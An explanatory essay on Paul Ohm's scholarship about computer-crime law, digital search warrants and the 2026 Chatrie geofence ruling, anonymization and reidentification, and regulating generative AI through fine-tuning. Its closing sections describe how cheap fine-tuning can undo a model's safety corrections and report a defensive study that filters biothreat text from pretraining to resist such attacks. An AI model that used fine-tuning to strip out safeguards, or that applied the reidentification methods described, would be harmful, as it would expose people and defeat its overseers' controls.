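# Paul Ohm's scholarship on technology law and his work at Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law and Policy

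## Ohm's career and his work on computer crime and surveillance

Paul Ohm is a professor at Georgetown University Law Center who writes about privacy, computer crime, police surveillance and artificial intelligence. He earned degrees in computer science and electrical engineering at Yale, then worked for several years as a programmer and network administrator before going to law school at UCLA. He still writes thousands of lines of code a year, according to *Paul Ohm*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, the University of Colorado center where he was once faculty director.

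Ohm clerked for two federal judges and then became a trial attorney in the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section. He joined the department in the early 2000s, according to MLex's *Privacy Corner*. He taught at the University of Colorado Law School from 2005 to 2015, according to Justia's directory entry, *Paul Ohm*. While there he wrote "Broken Promises of Privacy", his widely debated article on the failure of anonymization. He was also a Senior Policy Advisor from 2012 to 2013 at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, including much of privacy law. Neither biography describes his duties there or connects him with a particular report, rule or case, so the post alone doesn't justify crediting him with anything the agency did in those years.

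Ohm was associate dean for academic affairs at Georgetown from 2018 to 2021 and became the law school's Chief Data Officer in 2020. He is a faculty director of Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy (the Institute), a center for teaching and policy work on technology, and of the school's separate Center on Privacy and Technology.

### Rare hackers and broad laws

In *The Myth of the Superuser*, Ohm (2008) argued that lawmakers write computer-crime rules with a rare user in mind, one so skilled that ordinary technical obstacles do not stop him, and that those rules then apply to everyone else. He had summarized the argument a year earlier on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, where he listed six harms that follow from the myth. He wrote mostly about overbroad criminal laws and intrusions on civil liberties. The other four were guilt by association, the cost of pursuing people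 who are hard to catch, possibly needless spending on computer security, and flawed scholarship.

His main example was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal federal law against hacking. Congress kept widening it, Ohm wrote, because it feared an American version of Onel de Guzman, who confessed to writing the "I LOVE YOU" virus and escaped punishment because Philippine law did not cover the harm he had caused. As evidence, Ohm cited the stories about anonymous master hackers in the congressional reports that accompany the amendments, especially a 1996 Senate report. By 2007, as he read it, the statute had become so broad that a person might commit a felony by breaching a contract, copying a program from a floppy disk to an employer's laptop, or sending a lot of email. Even if prosecutors never charged such conduct, the FBI could investigate it and read the suspect's messages. The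 Supreme Court later narrowed part of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to open a file do not exceed their authorized access merely by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

Counting hacker stories in committee reports shows what legislators and their staff had in mind. It is weaker evidence that the stories made the statute broad, since Congress might have wanted a flexible law anyway to cover technology it could not foresee.

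Ohm's other example is search warrants for computers. Agents' affidavits routinely stated that criminals "have been known" to use encryption, kill switches and steganography (hiding data inside other data), and that file names reveal almost nothing because anyone can change them. Judges who accepted this let the police search every file on a machine, sometimes off-site and for months. But a person who emails a death threat may have no motive or tools for hiding evidence in such elaborate ways. Ohm wanted judges to ask for some showing of "criminal tradecraft", or evidence that the type of criminal under investigation tends to use these tactics. He did not want this standard to be very demanding.

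Ohm's argument allows that Superusers exist, as Daniel Barth-Jones observed in an essay on privacy risks excerpted in *Re-identification Risks and Myths, Superusers and Super Stories* (Dissent, 2012). It depends on their being rare enough that lawmakers should mostly plan for other people. A good reply is that a single attacker can damage a great many machines, as Ohm's own example of de Guzman's virus shows, so the number of experts is a poor measure of the risk. Someone who finds a flaw can also build a tool that exploits it, which people who could never have found the flaw can then run. Still, the Philippine case exposed a gap in the criminal law that a ban on releasing destructive code would have filled, and Congress did not need to extend the law to breaches of contract as well.

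AI that can hack without human help strengthens the reply to Ohm's argument. An ordinary hacking tool still needs someone to choose a target and adapt the attack when it fails, but a model that does this work itself gives an expert's skill to anyone who can run it. Ohm's assumption that dangerous skill is rare becomes harder to defend as such models spread.

Ohm's objection to broad statutes holds up better against AI than his premise does. A break-in carried out with an AI agent is still a break-in, and a law against break-ins can cover it without also covering the employee with the floppy disk. His proposal for computer warrants is harder to defend. If cheap software can hide files competently, an investigator can more plausibly suspect that an unsophisticated person used it. Whether people accused of a given crime actually use such software is still a factual question, and Ohm wanted judges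 to ask it.

### What a warrant should require

Ohm has a standing disagreement with Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar now at Stanford Law School, over judges' power to limit computer searches in advance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires that a warrant rest on probable cause (roughly, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence) and describe particularly what the police may search and seize. Kerr had argued that magistrates should not use warrants to restrict how officers examine a computer. Ohm replied with "Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges", and Kerr said he was keeping his position (*Paul Ohm on Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure*, 2011).

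In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a string of robberies had made a phone company turn over a suspect's cell-site records without a warrant. These records show roughly where a phone was whenever it connected to the network. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court declined to extend that doctrine to seven days of cell-site data. It reasoned that such records reveal far more than a list of dialed numbers, and that people don't share them in the ordinary sense because modern life is hardly possible without a phone.

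Ohm regarded *Carpenter* as a large break with earlier law, and titled his 2019 article on it "The Many Revolutions of Carpenter". His reading also appears in *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Cain, Crump, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), which he and seven others filed in March 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The brief treats *Carpenter* as a decision about power. The professors write that although the legal test concerns what privacy people can reasonably expect, the central goal of the Fourth Amendment is to limit law enforcement. They argue that courts should therefore prevent "a passive inheritance of digital omniscience", in which the police gain access to every new store of data simply because some company has created it. On this view, a judge must look beyond the device in the case to what the police will be able to do in a few years.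 There is precedent for this in *Carpenter*, where the Court took account of the growing precision of cell-site data, and in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), on thermal imaging of a home, where it allowed for better scanners still in development.

*Carpenter* addressed when police need a warrant, but Ohm has long doubted how much protection a warrant gives. The privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy quotes his description of warrant and probable-cause requirements as "often quite toothless" alongside a study by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley. In the study, 98% of warrant reviews ended in approval, over 93% on first submission, and the median review took three minutes. The high approval rate could mean that officers submit only strong applications, but a three-minute review is harder to explain away, at least for a warrant that covers the contents of a hard drive or a company's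 whole database.

Ohm and the law professor Susan Freiwald propose a remedy in *Superwarrants* (2026). Superwarrants are warrants that carry conditions beyond judicial review, probable cause and particularity. A judge may limit how long surveillance continues, require the police to filter out material unrelated to the crime ("minimization"), and permit the most invasive methods only as a last resort ("necessity"). Ohm and Freiwald argue that courts have steadily added such conditions for at least 60 years, as wiretaps, hidden cameras and large hard drives came into use, although most scholars regard the conditions as unusual and best left to legislators. They want judges to do the same for new kinds of location tracking and for AI systems that predict or infer facts about people.

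Case law supports their position. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court faulted a wiretap statute for lacking safeguards of this kind, and in *United States v. Torres* (1984), a federal appeals court required a showing of necessity for video surveillance that the federal Wiretap Act did not cover. But the approval figures suggest that a judge who spends three minutes on an application may spend only ten seconds on its necessity paragraph. Agents can also write boilerplate about necessity as easily as they did about hidden files. Conditions that apply after the judge has signed, such as a time limit or a duty to filter, depend less on careful reading.

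### Geofence warrants and the *Chatrie* decision

Police use geofence warrants when they know where a crime happened but have no suspect. They draw a virtual boundary around the scene and compel a company to identify the phones that were inside it around the time of the crime. Google was the usual recipient because its optional Location History service logged a user's position about every two minutes. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020.

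Google and law enforcement officials worked out a three-step procedure. Google first hands over location data, without names, for every device inside the boundary. Officers then choose some of those devices and get a longer location history for each, including movements outside the boundary. Finally, they choose a smaller group from these, and Google discloses the users' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

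In May 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage did not identify him, but he had appeared to be talking on a cell phone as he approached. In June the police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on users within a 150-meter radius of the credit union. Google produced anonymized data on 19 users, then more detailed location data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. One of the three, Okello Chatrie, asked the courts to suppress the evidence.

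The eight professors considered it beyond doubt that this was a search, so they wrote mainly about what would come next. A geofence warrant is a kind of "reverse search", which combs the records of many people, nearly all innocent, for a few who match some attribute. Police already ask search engines who typed a given phrase. Cain and colleagues expect them to ask cloud companies for everyone's photographs of a protest, and AI companies for every user who chatted about setting fire to a building in a certain area. Police can also use the results of one search in another. For example, a geofence might place someone at a scene, a camera might show an object in that person's hands, and an image search might find others who touched it.

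The professors' chatbot example is a prediction, since the case they cite, an arson prosecution over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, involved a search aimed at a known suspect. Their concern about innocent people is better supported, because geofence data has already led to false accusations against at least two men, Zachary McCoy and Jorge Molina. Chat logs may be worse evidence than location data because people use chatbots for role play, fantasy and idle curiosity.

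They asked the Court to hold that the warrant violated Chatrie's rights, and preferably to treat reverse searches as general searches, the open-ended rummaging that the Fourth Amendment was meant to end. If the Court would not go that far, they wanted it to allow reverse searches only when necessary and only for serious crimes, with close attention to bystanders' privacy. Ohm signed as an individual. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Rights Groups to Supreme Court* (2026) describes a different brief, which Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology joined with the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

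On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found Location History more intrusive than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. Location History placed a phone within about 20 meters, while the cell-site records placed Carpenter's phone in a sector of at least an eighth of a square mile. It also logged about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the ground that the location records were Chatrie's own property.

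The professors therefore won on the point they had argued least. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, along with all of the professors' arguments on particularity and necessity. A footnote also leaves open the possibility of a warrantless geofence search in an emergency, which would be hard to reconcile with a complete ban on reverse searches. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, came closest to the brief's position. She would have held at least the later two steps unconstitutional because the warrant let officers choose whom to examine more closely and gave no criteria for choosing.

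The decision may matter little to Chatrie, or to geofence warrants served on Google. Courts may still admit the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when police reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves invalid. And since July 2025 Google has kept Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer search the data for the police. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, called the majority opinion advisory because it did not disturb the appeals court's finding of good faith. He argued separately that Google's change had left the question with little continuing importance. But the ruling's reasoning extends beyond location records. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and she compared location records to emails, photographs and calendars. Conversations with a chatbot seem to fit that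 description. If they do, police will generally need a warrant to search them in reverse, though what such a warrant must contain is still unsettled. The professors had also warned that courts would excuse each new kind of reverse search on grounds of good faith, and the ruling does not prevent that.

Kerr (2026) took a different view of the case in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, arguing that the right question is whether a technique is the modern equivalent of physically breaking into someone's house or papers. He accepted that people have rights in a "virtual private locker", such as a Dropbox account or stored email. He thought Location History probably was not one, because Google generated the records and users could only switch the service on or off, view the entries and delete them. Kagan and Gorsuch both understood that users could also edit the data, so part of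 this dispute is about how Location History worked. Kerr also argued that *Carpenter* did not help Chatrie, who had chosen to turn the service on. Five justices rejected that argument, noting that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had warned Android owners that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise.

Kerr's position on warrants is intact. He denies that geofence warrants are inherently general warrants. He argues that if the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for a kind of search, there must be a way to write a valid one. He thinks the opening request in Chatrie's case was narrow enough in time and space, but that the legality of the second step was unclear. That doubt puts him fairly close to Jackson. Kerr had suggested that the justices focus on the warrant, where he thought they were more likely to agree, but they did the reverse. In Stanford Law School's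 *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on a phone than in what they do at home.

Ohm's proposal for Congress is closer to Kerr's view of warrants than the professors' brief is. Four days after the brief, Ohm (2026), in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, recommended a new section of the federal law on access to data held by online providers. It would ban reverse searches by default but permit geofence warrants for serious crimes when other methods are inadequate. A judge would supervise Google's three steps, and the law would cap the number of people the police could identify. But the professors state in their brief that no warrant ranging over the data of hundreds of millions of people can satisfy the particularity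 requirement. If so, Congress cannot authorize one. The two documents are consistent only if the bill is a fallback in case courts decline to forbid such searches outright.

In the Midlothian robbery, the police could probably have met both of the bill's conditions, since armed robbery is a serious crime and they applied for their warrant more than three weeks afterward, when interviews and footage had led nowhere. Supervision of the later steps would have made more difference. Officers at first sought further data and account information on all 19 users, and they shortened the list because Google insisted. Under Ohm's proposal, a judge would have made that decision.

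## Whether anonymized data can protect privacy

When police served a geofence warrant, Google first gave them location records without names. That step relied on anonymization, altering a database so that the people in it are hard to identify. Ohm had argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that anonymization protects people much less than lawmakers and companies believed. Computer scientists had shown that they could often identify the people in anonymized records by linking the records to outside information, a process called reidentification. Yet Ohm found that nearly every privacy law, as he read them, made an exception for anonymized data. To qualify, a company usually had to delete only personally identifiable information (PII), data such as a name or social security number that a law treats as identifying a person.

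### How reidentification works

Suppose a hospital deletes its patients' names and publishes these records for research:

| ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60614 | 4/12/1961 | F | Depression |
| 60614 | 9/30/1974 | M | Asthma |
| 60657 | 9/30/1974 | M | Hepatitis C |

The city sells its voter list, which includes these entries:

| Name | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex |
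|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 60614 | 4/12/1961 | F |
| Tom Beck | 60657 | 9/30/1974 | M |
| Lena Ode | 60657 | 1/8/1990 | F |

Pairing rows with the same ZIP code, birth date and sex connects Ana Ruiz with depression and Tom Beck with hepatitis C. The man with asthma isn't on the voter list, so his record has no match. Each match is reliable only if nobody else shares the same three facts. If a woman in Ruiz's ZIP code has the same birth date but never registered to vote, the depression record might be hers.

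The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. Philippe Golle could not reproduce her figure and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Ohm cites both studies, but he uses 87% in his main text and mentions Golle only in the footnotes. Most people are unique on either estimate, but on Golle's, more than a third share all three facts with at least one other person.

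Sweeney also carried out the attack. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, without names but with nearly a hundred other attributes for each visit. Governor William Weld assured the public that the agency had protected patients' privacy. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter rolls for $20. Six people on the rolls had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She used these details to identify his hospital records and sent his diagnoses and prescriptions to his office.

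In August 2006 AOL posted 20 million search queries that 650,000 people had typed over three months. It had replaced each username with a number, so researchers could still tell which searches came from the same person. User 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people named Arnold. Two *New York Times* reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL fired both the researcher who had released the data and the researcher's supervisor, and its chief technology officer resigned.

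Two months later Netflix released 100 million movie ratings by nearly half a million subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, calculated that someone who knew when a subscriber had rated six movies, to within two weeks, could identify that subscriber 99% of the time. Someone who knew the exact ratings for just two movies, and the dates to within three days, could identify 68% of subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the data with the public ratings of 50 users of IMDb, a movie website, and found two near-certain matches.

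Those percentages assume that the attacker already has accurate information about the target, so they don't measure how often a real attack would work. Two matches out of 50 isn't a success rate either, because some of the 50 may not have been in the Netflix data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which recommended Ohm's article, pointed out that many such studies were proofs of concept. They showed that an attacker could identify some people from this kind of data, but not how many.

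### Useful data and the "database of ruin"

"Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both," Ohm wrote. Deleting ZIP code, birth date and sex from the hospital's table would prevent the join, but researchers could no longer use the table to study who gets hepatitis C or where. Replacing birth dates with birth years is a compromise, but the remaining details may still match something an attacker knows.

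The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved a version of Ohm's claim that useful data cannot be perfectly anonymous. She showed that any useful database can reveal a private fact when combined with some piece of outside information. In her example, someone who knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can learn her height from a published average. Ohm agreed that restricting statistics on average height for this reason would be foolish. Dwork's proof rules out perfect anonymity, meaning a guarantee against every possible attacker, but it does not show that a particular dataset is dangerous. To support his claim in practice, Ohm relied on an experiment by Justin Brickell and Shmatikov, who tested several common anonymization methods and found that even modest gains in privacy destroyed nearly all of the data's value for analysis.

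Ohm worried more about how leaks add up than about any single leak, because each successful match gives an attacker more outside information to use on the next database. A list of movies might connect a person's Facebook profile to a username on IMDb, and the username might lead to posts on a support site for victims of child abuse. He called the potential result the "database of ruin," a collection of all the facts, now scattered across many companies' computers, that an enemy could use to blackmail, harass or defraud someone. He believed that almost everyone in the developed world has at least one such fact stored on a computer. The Netflix study supports the mechanism, but Ohm had no measurement of its scale, and he conceded in a footnote that how many people have nothing to fear is a difficult empirical question.

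Privacy laws mostly covered companies that held names or plainly sensitive facts, and did not cover companies whose data could connect the two. Ohm wanted new rules for the largest of these connecting companies, including credit bureaus, data brokers and search engines. He called them "large entropy reducers". Entropy here means the remaining uncertainty about whom a record describes.

Ohm considered several gentler remedies and found them inadequate. One was to leave data unregulated and punish only people who use it for blackmail or fraud. He favored such punishment but thought it came too late, because nobody can separate two databases again once someone has published the link between them.

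Ohm also did not expect technology to solve the problem. Some methods protect privacy better than deleting names. An administrator can keep the data and answer researchers' questions about it, and "differential privacy" adds carefully calculated random noise to the answers so that they reveal very little about any one person. But these methods are slower and more expensive, and the noise can spoil a result. A city using noisy census data to plan a bus line for elderly residents might put it in the wrong place. Future methods also cannot protect data that has already been released.

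Ohm thought a general ban on reidentification would fail because nobody could detect violations. If Amazon gave anonymized purchase records to a marketing firm and the firm secretly worked out who the customers were, the firm would make more money and Amazon would never know. He was more hopeful about narrow bans that prohibited trusted recipients of a particular database from reidentifying people in it.

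### The five-factor test

Ohm proposed that regulators judge the risk in each setting instead of asking whether a field of data counts as personally identifiable information. They would consider five factors: how the administrator handles the data, whether the release is public or private, how much data there is, who has a motive to reidentify people, and how much the recipients can be trusted. They would then weigh the risk against the benefits of sharing.

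AOL's search logs do badly on all five. AOL changed the usernames but left the text of the queries, and it posted the logs where anyone could download them. Three months of searches gave a reader many clues about each person. Bloggers were motivated by curiosity, and a blackmailer would have had a stronger motive. AOL could not trust the recipients because it did not know who they were. Search logs do help companies and researchers improve online services, which Ohm considered important but less so than saving lives. He recommended that the law limit how long companies may store search queries and sharply restrict outsiders' access to them.

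For medical research, the same test led him to propose more sharing. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main federal regulation on health data, exempts records once 18 kinds of identifying information are removed or altered. Ohm would have scrapped that exemption and let researchers give verified colleagues nearly complete records, including birth dates and full ZIP codes. In return, they would accept safeguards such as audit trails and penalties for reidentifying patients.

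### The case for anonymization

The law professor Jane Yakowitz answered Ohm in "Tragedy of the Data Commons" (2011). Her "commons" is the pool of records that researchers share. One person can withdraw their records with little effect on research, but if many do so, everyone loses the studies that depend on the pool. Ohm's footnotes cite a survey of epidemiologists that supports her concern. Two-thirds said the HIPAA Privacy Rule had made research substantially more difficult, while only a quarter said it had increased patients' privacy and confidence.

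Ohm's plan for medical data partly answers this objection because it would give established researchers more data than they have now. But he also thought regulators should often ban public releases, even of information that seems harmless. Such bans would shut out people outside a network of trusted researchers, such as a student or a journalist who wants to check a published finding.

Khaled El Emam, a specialist in deidentifying health data, complained that Ohm had drawn broad conclusions from poorly deidentified datasets. He preferred the example of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest that used patient data from California. Before the data was released, Narayanan tried to reidentify patients and, according to El Emam, failed to identify any. The contest's terms also prohibited reidentification. El Emam accepted that many organizations do not follow best practices when they release data.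 This was one of Ohm's answers to the criticism. He had argued that if Netflix and AOL got anonymization wrong, thousands of less expert companies were probably doing worse.

Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, defended deidentification in a 2014 report that relied heavily on estimates of how likely reidentification was. They conceded that deidentification is inadequate for high-dimensional data, which has many facts about each person. Narayanan and the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *No silver bullet* that most interesting datasets are now high-dimensional, and that no effective way to anonymize location data is known. That is a reason to doubt the protection in Google's first geofence step. They also noted that the skills needed to reidentify people are widely available. Ohm, who had criticized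 lawmakers for exaggerating the threat from rare expert hackers, made the same point in his own defense, saying that most people who have taken a database course could probably do what the Netflix researchers did.

The two sides disagreed even about the Heritage data. Narayanan had estimated that about one patient in eight would be identifiable to someone who also knew seven diagnosis codes. In the comments on Narayanan and Felten's reply, Luk Arbuckle doubted that an attacker would know that much.

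The main dispute is over how likely a real attack is and whether anyone can measure that likelihood. A statistician can calculate how many records are unique once someone specifies what the attacker knows, but nobody can specify what every future attacker will know. Counting past attacks doesn't help much, because researchers tend to publish attacks on weakly protected data, which makes the risk look larger, while companies that reidentify people for profit keep quiet, which makes it look smaller.

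A hospital choosing between birth dates and birth years can calculate which leaves fewer patients unique, even if it cannot calculate the chance of an attack. Narayanan and Felten therefore went too far when they called the whole effort to quantify reidentification "a fundamentally meaningless exercise". Ohm's test also depends on such comparisons. He doubted that experts could give exact probabilities, but thought they could at least grade methods as high, medium or low risk.

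Language models probably increase the risk most for text data. Reporters found Thelma Arnold by reading her searches and working out what they implied about her. A model can read the searches of all 650,000 users and, if it has access to the web, look up the places and surnames in them. People whom no reporter had reason to pick out were protected by the amount of human work needed to identify them, and they lose that protection. It is harder to identify people in a hospital table with only birth years and three-digit ZIP codes, because the table lacks detail. Older estimates of risk are therefore least reliable for search logs, chat transcripts and doctors' notes.

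### Regulating the process

*Anonymization and Risk* (Rubinstein and Hartzog, 2016) proposes a way around the stalemate between "formalists", who want mathematical proof of privacy, and "pragmatists", who want something workable. The law would require reasonable precautions before a release, and compliance would not depend solely on whether the data turned out to be anonymous. The proposal is modeled on data security law, which requires companies to assess their risks regularly and maintain safeguards but does not treat every breach as proof of fault. The precautions would depend on the volume and sensitivity of the data, who receives it and for what use, how the company has treated it and controls access to it, and what the people described have agreed to or would expect.

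This list overlaps heavily with Ohm's. Like Ohm, who preferred "scrub", Rubinstein and Hartzog dislike the word "anonymization", which suggests success when it may describe only an attempt. Their proposal reduces the need for exact probabilities, but someone must still decide which precautions are reasonable for a given dataset. They would largely defer to industry standards, and companies that profit from sharing data will help write them. A person whose medical record gets out despite reasonable precautions may also have no remedy.

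They saw the beginnings of their approach in a standard the FTC published in March 2012. Under it, the agency's recommended privacy protections don't apply to consumer data if a company takes reasonable measures to deidentify the data, publicly commits not to reidentify it, and contractually forbids recipients from doing so. The FTC can enforce the public commitment by treating a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. The contract resembles the narrow bans that Ohm thought might work, though a company may still never learn that a recipient has broken it.

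Like Ohm's test, the standard covers people's behavior as well as their treatment of the data. The FTC did not necessarily take the idea from him, and he may not yet have joined the agency when it published the standard.

### The European definition of personal data

Ohm predicted the opposite problem for the EU's Data Protection Directive. He expected advances in reidentification to extend it to almost all data, because it covered any information that someone could link to a person "directly or indirectly". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, has a similarly broad definition of personal data.

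In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited that expansion in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, a practice called pseudonymization, and kept the key linking the codes to the names. The court held that pseudonymized data is not always personal data, which the National Law Review describes as a more "relative" approach than before. The same comments can be personal data for the Board, which has the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify who wrote them.

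The ruling fits Ohm's five factors, which also depend on who holds the data and what that holder is likely to do. But it conflicts with his response to Google. He had rejected the company's claim that the internet addresses it held were not personal data because other companies had the records linking them to customers. By that logic, he wrote, a national ID number would not be personal data for any private company, since only the government can say for certain whose it is. Judging data separately for each holder could also exempt the companies in the middle of the chain that he most wanted to regulate.

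In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published by Truth on the Market, supported the change, as well as letting the Commission specify when pseudonymization takes data outside the GDPR. The board of national data protection regulators and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions opposed the change in February 2026 (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They said the new definition went against the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

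Member states sided with the authorities and agreed on October 21, 2026, to keep the existing definition, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But their position adds wording on pseudonymization and on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), which could bring back part of the relative approach. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has settled its own position. The court's reading of the existing definition stands until the law changes.

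A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) cites the ban on reidentification in the EU's 2025 health data law when discussing how identifiable people are. Given his objection to bans, Ohm would probably be skeptical of treating data as safer because the law forbids an attack that nobody can detect. But this ban applies to users of health data under that law, so it is closer to the narrow bans he was willing to consider.

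### What Ohm has kept and changed

In 2010, Ohm wanted the United States to adopt a comprehensive privacy law that set a minimum for everyone, along with stricter rules for particular sectors. In *Focusing Privacy Law*, Ohm (2025) still supports both but expects less of a comprehensive law, predicting that any that Congress passed would be "watered down, managerial, and incomplete". He urges lawmakers to work at the same time on focused laws, such as laws governing narrowly defined categories of sensitive information.

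That example fits awkwardly with "Broken Promises", where Ohm warned regulators not to put too much weight on sensitivity, because an attacker can build most of the database of ruin from facts that seem harmless. Focused laws may be easier to pass, and they can protect the most damaging secrets. But a law covering only medical information would protect the diagnoses in the hospital's table and leave the voter list and the movie ratings as available as before.

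## How the law should shape AI models, and what compliance will cost

Ohm has long urged lawyers to learn how engineers build the systems that lawyers want to regulate. In *Playing with the Data* (2017), he and David Lehr complained that legal scholars wrote mostly about finished machine-learning models and neglected the work of building them. They divided machine learning into eight steps, from defining the problem to deploying the model. Someone who cleans a dataset or chooses which outcome to predict can make a model discriminate, and a lawyer who studies only the finished model may miss both the cause and the easiest remedy.

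### Four ways to change a model

In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (2024), Ohm applied the same approach to generative AI models, which produce text or images. He described four ways to shape their output.

In pretraining, a company trains a neural network on an enormous amount of data to give it general abilities. The resulting base model can continue a passage of text fluently but is poor at conversation and may write racist speech or instructions for weapons. In fine-tuning, engineers train that model further, using a smaller set of examples or people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way. Ohm counts all training after the base model as fine-tuning. Users can then steer the finished model with prompts, and the company running it can add filters, separate programs that block certain questions or answers.

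| Method | Cost in 2024 | Who can use it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tens of millions of dollars or more | The richest technology companies and countries | It stays in the model |
| Fine-tuning | A few dollars to millions | Anyone with access to the model, data and some technical skill | It stays in the model, but further fine-tuning can alter it |
| Prompting | Almost nothing | Any user | One session |
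| Filtering | Varies widely | Whoever runs the system around the model | As long as the filter is in place |

Ohm gives an example of how cheap fine-tuning can be. In early 2024, OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fine-tune GPT-3.5. One pass through a dataset of 10,000 sentences with 100 tokens each, or a million tokens in total, would cost $8. OpenAI's own example assumed three passes, which would cost $24.

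The $8 doesn't include the cost of producing the sentences. If an expert earning $60 an hour spent five minutes on each one, the dataset would cost $50,000. Ohm acknowledged that good data can make fine-tuning as expensive as pretraining, and that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and many months fine-tuning GPT-4 to avoid harmful answers. His example is therefore a better guide to an outsider's cost of altering a model than to a company's cost of obeying a court order.

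### The case for fine-tuning

Ohm concluded that courts and regulators should direct most of their demands at fine-tuning. If a legislature wanted chatbots to be polite, a company could try to delete every rude passage from billions of documents before pretraining, but it would miss many and delete harmless ones. Google had this problem with C4, a dataset for training language models. It removed every web page containing a term from a list of obscenities, and because the list included "gay sex", it removed a disproportionate number of pages on LGBTQ topics. Fine-tuning might need only a few thousand labeled examples, because the model can already produce fluent language. The company could also test the result and try again, which it could not afford to do with pretraining.

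Fine-tuning also suits a judge who wants to stop a model from defaming one person while changing as little else as possible. Ohm conceded that a filter blocking the person's name could be more reliable. But anyone who obtains the model itself can run it without the filter.

Ohm's argument about legislation is weaker. Laws on the design of technology tend to use general words such as "fair", and he doubted that these would tell an engineer what to do during pretraining. But they give little more guidance during fine-tuning.

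Ohm's main case study was bias. Lawyers had learned from older systems that biased data produces biased models, which suggested cleaning the data before training. He cited Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, who found that engineers could fairly easily use fine-tuning to correct bias from pretraining, with little or no loss of accuracy. Other research suggested leaving biased material in the pretraining data to give fine-tuning a clear target. But some studies found that models performed better on standard tests when engineers dealt with bias during pretraining. Ohm thought it was too early to choose between the two stages and expected a combination to work best.

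He also conceded that fine-tuning is unpredictable. A change that stops a model from defaming someone might make it worse at math or slightly more racist, and users will look for ways around each fix.

Fine-tuning also can't resolve the claim that a company should never have trained on certain data. A newspaper may object to the copying itself, whatever the model later produces, and European data protection law may forbid a company to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Ohm took no position on whether such claims should succeed.

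European courts have not settled the copyright question. EU law generally permits "text and data mining", the automated analysis of works, unless the owner opts out. In LG München I (2025), a regional court in Munich held that this exception covers copying works to assemble a training dataset, but not copying them to train the model. That case is on appeal. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wrote in November 2026 that the exception does usually cover training if the company has lawful access to the works. His opinion doesn't bind the court, and he addressed training only for completeness because he considered the questions about it inadmissible.

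### Later evidence on training

Ohm's preference for fine-tuning is hardest to defend for models that anyone can download, because fine-tuning is cheap enough for a stranger to undo a company's corrections. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested an alternative in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Then they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering resisted this attack more than ten times as well as existing safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

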